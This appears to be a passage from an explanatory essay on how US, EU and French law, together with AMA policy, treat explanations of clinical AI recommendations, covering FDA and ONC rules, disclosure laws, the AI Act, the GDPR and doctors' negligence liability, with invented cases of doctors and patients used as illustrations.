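Most of this is evidence of reliability, the kind that Durán and Jongsma want, and only a small part concerns the individual recommendation. The guidance gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program fails the fourth condition because the developer doesn't say clearly which inputs the program uses, gives too little detail about the data, and doesn't show "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A feature attribution could list those variables, but the guidance doesn't recommend that developers test whether the list is faithful to the model.

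The table applies the guidance to some of the earlier invented systems.

| Software | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale's sepsis alert | Device | It raises an alarm about an urgent, life-threatening condition |
| The same alert, run from a readable score sheet | Device | The decision is just as urgent |
| Heat map for pneumonia | Device | The software analyses an X-ray |
| Mr Osei's prostate model, as Dr Lind saw it | Probably a device | She could not review the basis of the estimates |
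| The prostate model with its inputs, validation results and key variables shown | Probably free of FDA enforcement | It supports a decision that can wait, provided it uses only accepted information from reports and tests |

An explanation changes the legal position of only one model, the prostate model. Most of the experiments with heat maps concern software that the FDA regulates no matter how well its outputs are explained, and the FDA can authorise such software without any explanation of individual outputs.

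For software like the prostate model, the exemption replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. That is a doubtful exchange if doctors who can read the software's reasons still follow wrong advice about as often as doctors who can't. The danger is limited because the exemption does not cover urgent decisions and the guidance recommends giving doctors the validation results as well as the reasons. But doctors then have to judge the quality of the validation study themselves, without the FDA having checked it first.

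### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the changes as helpful clarifications rather than fundamental deregulation.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the doctor a list of options to be exempt, even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA still reads the Act this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It has not defined "clinically appropriate". Losing the list may not matter much for doctors' judgement, since a list of five diagnoses did not protect the radiologists in Spitzer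 and colleagues' experiment from wrong advice.

The FDA also moved its exclusion of urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Covington notes that the practical result is the same, but the move makes the reason clearer, since a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The guidance does not say exactly when a decision becomes urgent, but its examples help. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours cannot. Software that predicts sepsis in the next twelve hours would clearly be regulated.

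The new version also emphasizes usability more. Developers should present the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader. The new version contains very little about AI, and nothing about how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the conditions. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper does not set policy, but according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it suggests matching scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy, and assessing devices in a way loosely based on physician training.

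### Information for hospitals and notices for patients

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that holds patients' records. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to supply information about any predictive tools that came with it, such as how the tools had been developed and tested. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* describes the aim as giving clinical users a consistent set of information for assessing an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety. The rule had a wide reach because more than 96 per cent of hospitals used certified software.

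These "model cards" could have shown Dr Lind whether the prostate model's developers had tested it on men with an enlarged prostate, though the cards did not explain individual predictions.

The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes the requirement from 28 December. The rule also removes a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers may still have duties under the FDA's rules, anti-discrimination laws and their contracts with hospitals. A hospital that wants a model card will often have to negotiate for one.

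ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. But a hospital committee could use a model card when choosing software, even if busy doctors never open it. A study that measured only effects at the bedside would miss that benefit.

Some American states require doctors to tell patients when they use AI, a duty that ordinary consent law probably does not impose. Since September 2025, a Texas law, SB 1188, has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, to tell their patients. They must also review any records the AI creates. A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably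 possible in an emergency. Under these laws, Dr Lind would have to tell Mr Osei that she had used a model, but not how reliable it was or why it gave him 24 per cent.

When generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical condition, California's AB 3030 requires a notice that AI produced it, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes, but it would still apply if a doctor approved fifty messages in ten minutes.

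### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The user, or "deployer", is the hospital or doctor, not the patient. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must describe functions that help explain an output only "where applicable", so the Article does not clearly oblige a developer to add a heat map or a list of influential features. A developer could argue that good validation figures and a clear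 account of what the output means are enough.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. The design must enable the people who oversee a system to

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The last two items protect a clinician's authority, and the others support her judgement. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on that list, but a hospital that allowed three minutes per patient would struggle to claim it had given enough support.

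Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that authorities use to decide who is eligible for public healthcare. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so Mr Osei could not use Article 86 to ask about the prostate model.

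Emergency triage is a borderline case because Annex III lists systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but some of these are also medical devices. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the Commission recognises this overlap in its draft guidelines. If a system falls into both categories, a patient has a good argument that Article 86 applies, since the Article doesn't exclude Annex III systems for being medical devices.

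The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For systems in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with fewer direct duties, but the final compromise kept them where they were. Until 2028, European hospitals depend mainly on device law for information about AI medical devices.

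### Data protection and the doctor's part in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, which are narrower for health data. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their data and, at least where a decision falls under Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

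The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

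For Mr Osei, such an account could be one sentence: the model would have estimated his risk under surveillance at 12 per cent instead of 24 if it had used the PSA result from before his infection. The ruling also requires an account of what was "actually applied", which is close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful.

But Mr Osei probably has no right to that sentence, because Dr Lind decided what to recommend and Mr Osei decided whether to accept it. The more a doctor really makes the decision, the less the GDPR entitles the patient to learn about the model. He could still ask for the score under the GDPR, because it is information about him.

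A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a doctor's signature alone is the human involvement. European data protection authorities advise that this involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice went further and treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

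Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which referred patients see a specialist, and its doctors confirm the model's answer in 995 of 1,000 cases after an average of eight seconds. A court could well find that the model made the decisions. The agreement alone would prove little, because the model might be right that often. Stronger evidence would be that the doctors also confirmed the answer for patients whose referral letters plainly contradicted it. Researchers treat over-reliance as a matter of performance, but it could therefore also determine whether a patient has a legal right to an explanation.

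This gives hospitals a mixed incentive. Showing an explanation on the screen helps a hospital argue that its doctors reviewed each case, even if they didn't read the explanation.

### French law and the American Medical Association

France has had a specific law on medical devices based on machine learning since 2021. According to French Business Law's translation, *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*, a professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must ensure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved must also know that the device is in use and have access to the patient's data and the results.

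In that translation, the Article also requires designers to ensure that it is "easy for users to understand how it works". The French text requires them to ensure the *explicabilité* (explainability) of the system's functioning for users. This is less demanding, since something can be explainable without being easy to understand. The duty concerns how the system works in general, and the users are usually clinicians. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu gives it a stronger reading, in which the manufacturer must be able to explain the machine's decision process. Lecture slides published by Bioética e Diplomacia (2024) discuss the provision under the heading of a patient's right to explainable algorithms and call it disappointing.

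In France, as in Texas, Dr Lind would have to tell Mr Osei about the model. French law might also require her to tell him the model's result for him, which the Texas laws do not explicitly require.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, cannot make law, but courts can consider professional norms when they decide what a careful doctor would do. In June 2025 the AMA adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy. Physicians should be able to access, interpret and act on the explanation, and an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, should determine whether a tool is explainable, not the developer. The policy also says that explainability cannot replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as clinical trials. It is therefore more cautious than the Cures Act, which can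 exempt software from FDA oversight if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

### Following or overriding explained advice

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and harmed her as a result. Courts have had little chance to apply this test to clinical AI, so most of what lawyers say about it is prediction.

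In Dr Parker's case, the guidelines left the choice between the full dose and monitoring to the doctor. A competent doctor could have chosen either, so PE-TER's recommendation would not by itself make either choice negligent. Her position would be harder if the standard treatment were clear and PE-TER recommended something else. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that the law then gives doctors a reason to keep to standard care, even if the AI is right, because doctors who do so are rarely liable. On this view, the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which limits the good it can do.

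Jurors may judge differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to assess a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed the patient. Accepting advice to give standard care made the physician seem less liable, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care had no similar effect. The experiment did not vary whether the advice came with an explanation.

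An explanation could help or hurt Dr Parker in court. If PE-TER's list showed that the system had left out the bleeding history, she could cite that as her reason for overriding its advice. If she had followed the advice and the patient had bled, the patient's lawyer could cite the same list as a warning that a careful doctor would have noticed. If the list wrongly indicated that PE-TER had taken full account of the bleeding history, following the advice would be easier to excuse, and the patient might have a better claim against the developer.

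A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a barge, shows how an explanation can widen a doctor's duty. A person is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that PE-TER has overlooked a fact in the notes and that the mistake will cause harm worth $200,000. The expected loss is $20. If searching the notes costs $40 of the doctor's time, the test does not require her to search. If a faithful list lets her find the omission in a minute, at a cost of $2, she is required to check it. Courts usually judge doctors by professional standards rather than this formula, but the same reasoning could influence what those standards become. The developer could argue that it gave the doctor everything she needed to catch the error.

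The maker of an opaque product may bear more of the legal risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove. French law has no special fault rules for medical AI. Simon Associés' *Retour sur les Assises Juridiques de la santé* (2023) explains that liability stays with professionals, institutions and producers, since the AI itself cannot be liable.

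None of these rules directly protects physicians from the personal consequences of disagreeing with an AI system, which those in Mansi and Riedl's interviews feared. Article 14 comes closest, because a hospital that punished doctors for overriding a system would struggle to show that they had any real power to override it.

### What the rules assume about explanations

Each rule depends on a belief about what people will do with the information they receive.

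| Rule | What it assumes | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, fourth condition | A doctor who can review the basis of advice will not rely mainly on the advice | A reviewable basis: inputs, validation and facts about the patient |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Informed users will notice errors and act on them | Instructions, interpretable output and the power to override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People can challenge a decision if they know the AI's part in it | An account of that part and of the main elements of the decision |
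| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People can contest a decision if they know how it used their data | An intelligible account, chiefly where no human was really involved |
| French Article L4001-3 | Users will understand a system that its designers can explain | Explainability for users and notice to patients |
| AMA policy | Physicians can judge and act on a good explanation | Explanations that an independent body has assessed, plus evidence of safety |

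The assumptions about patients are modest, since a person who learns that a decision rested on a wrong PSA result can object. The assumptions about clinicians are more doubtful. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians could review heat maps that exposed a biased model and were free to override it, but the heat maps did not make the model safe. A legal requirement that users be able to stay aware of automation bias might also be met with a paragraph in the manual, which is much easier than meeting a requirement that they resist it.

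A regulator could ask for evidence of how explanations affect doctors' judgement. The FDA's guidance already notes that developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation. Such a test might only check whether doctors can identify the inputs the software used. Developers could change it slightly to include some wrong recommendations, show the explanation to only half the doctors, and report how often each group followed the wrong ones.
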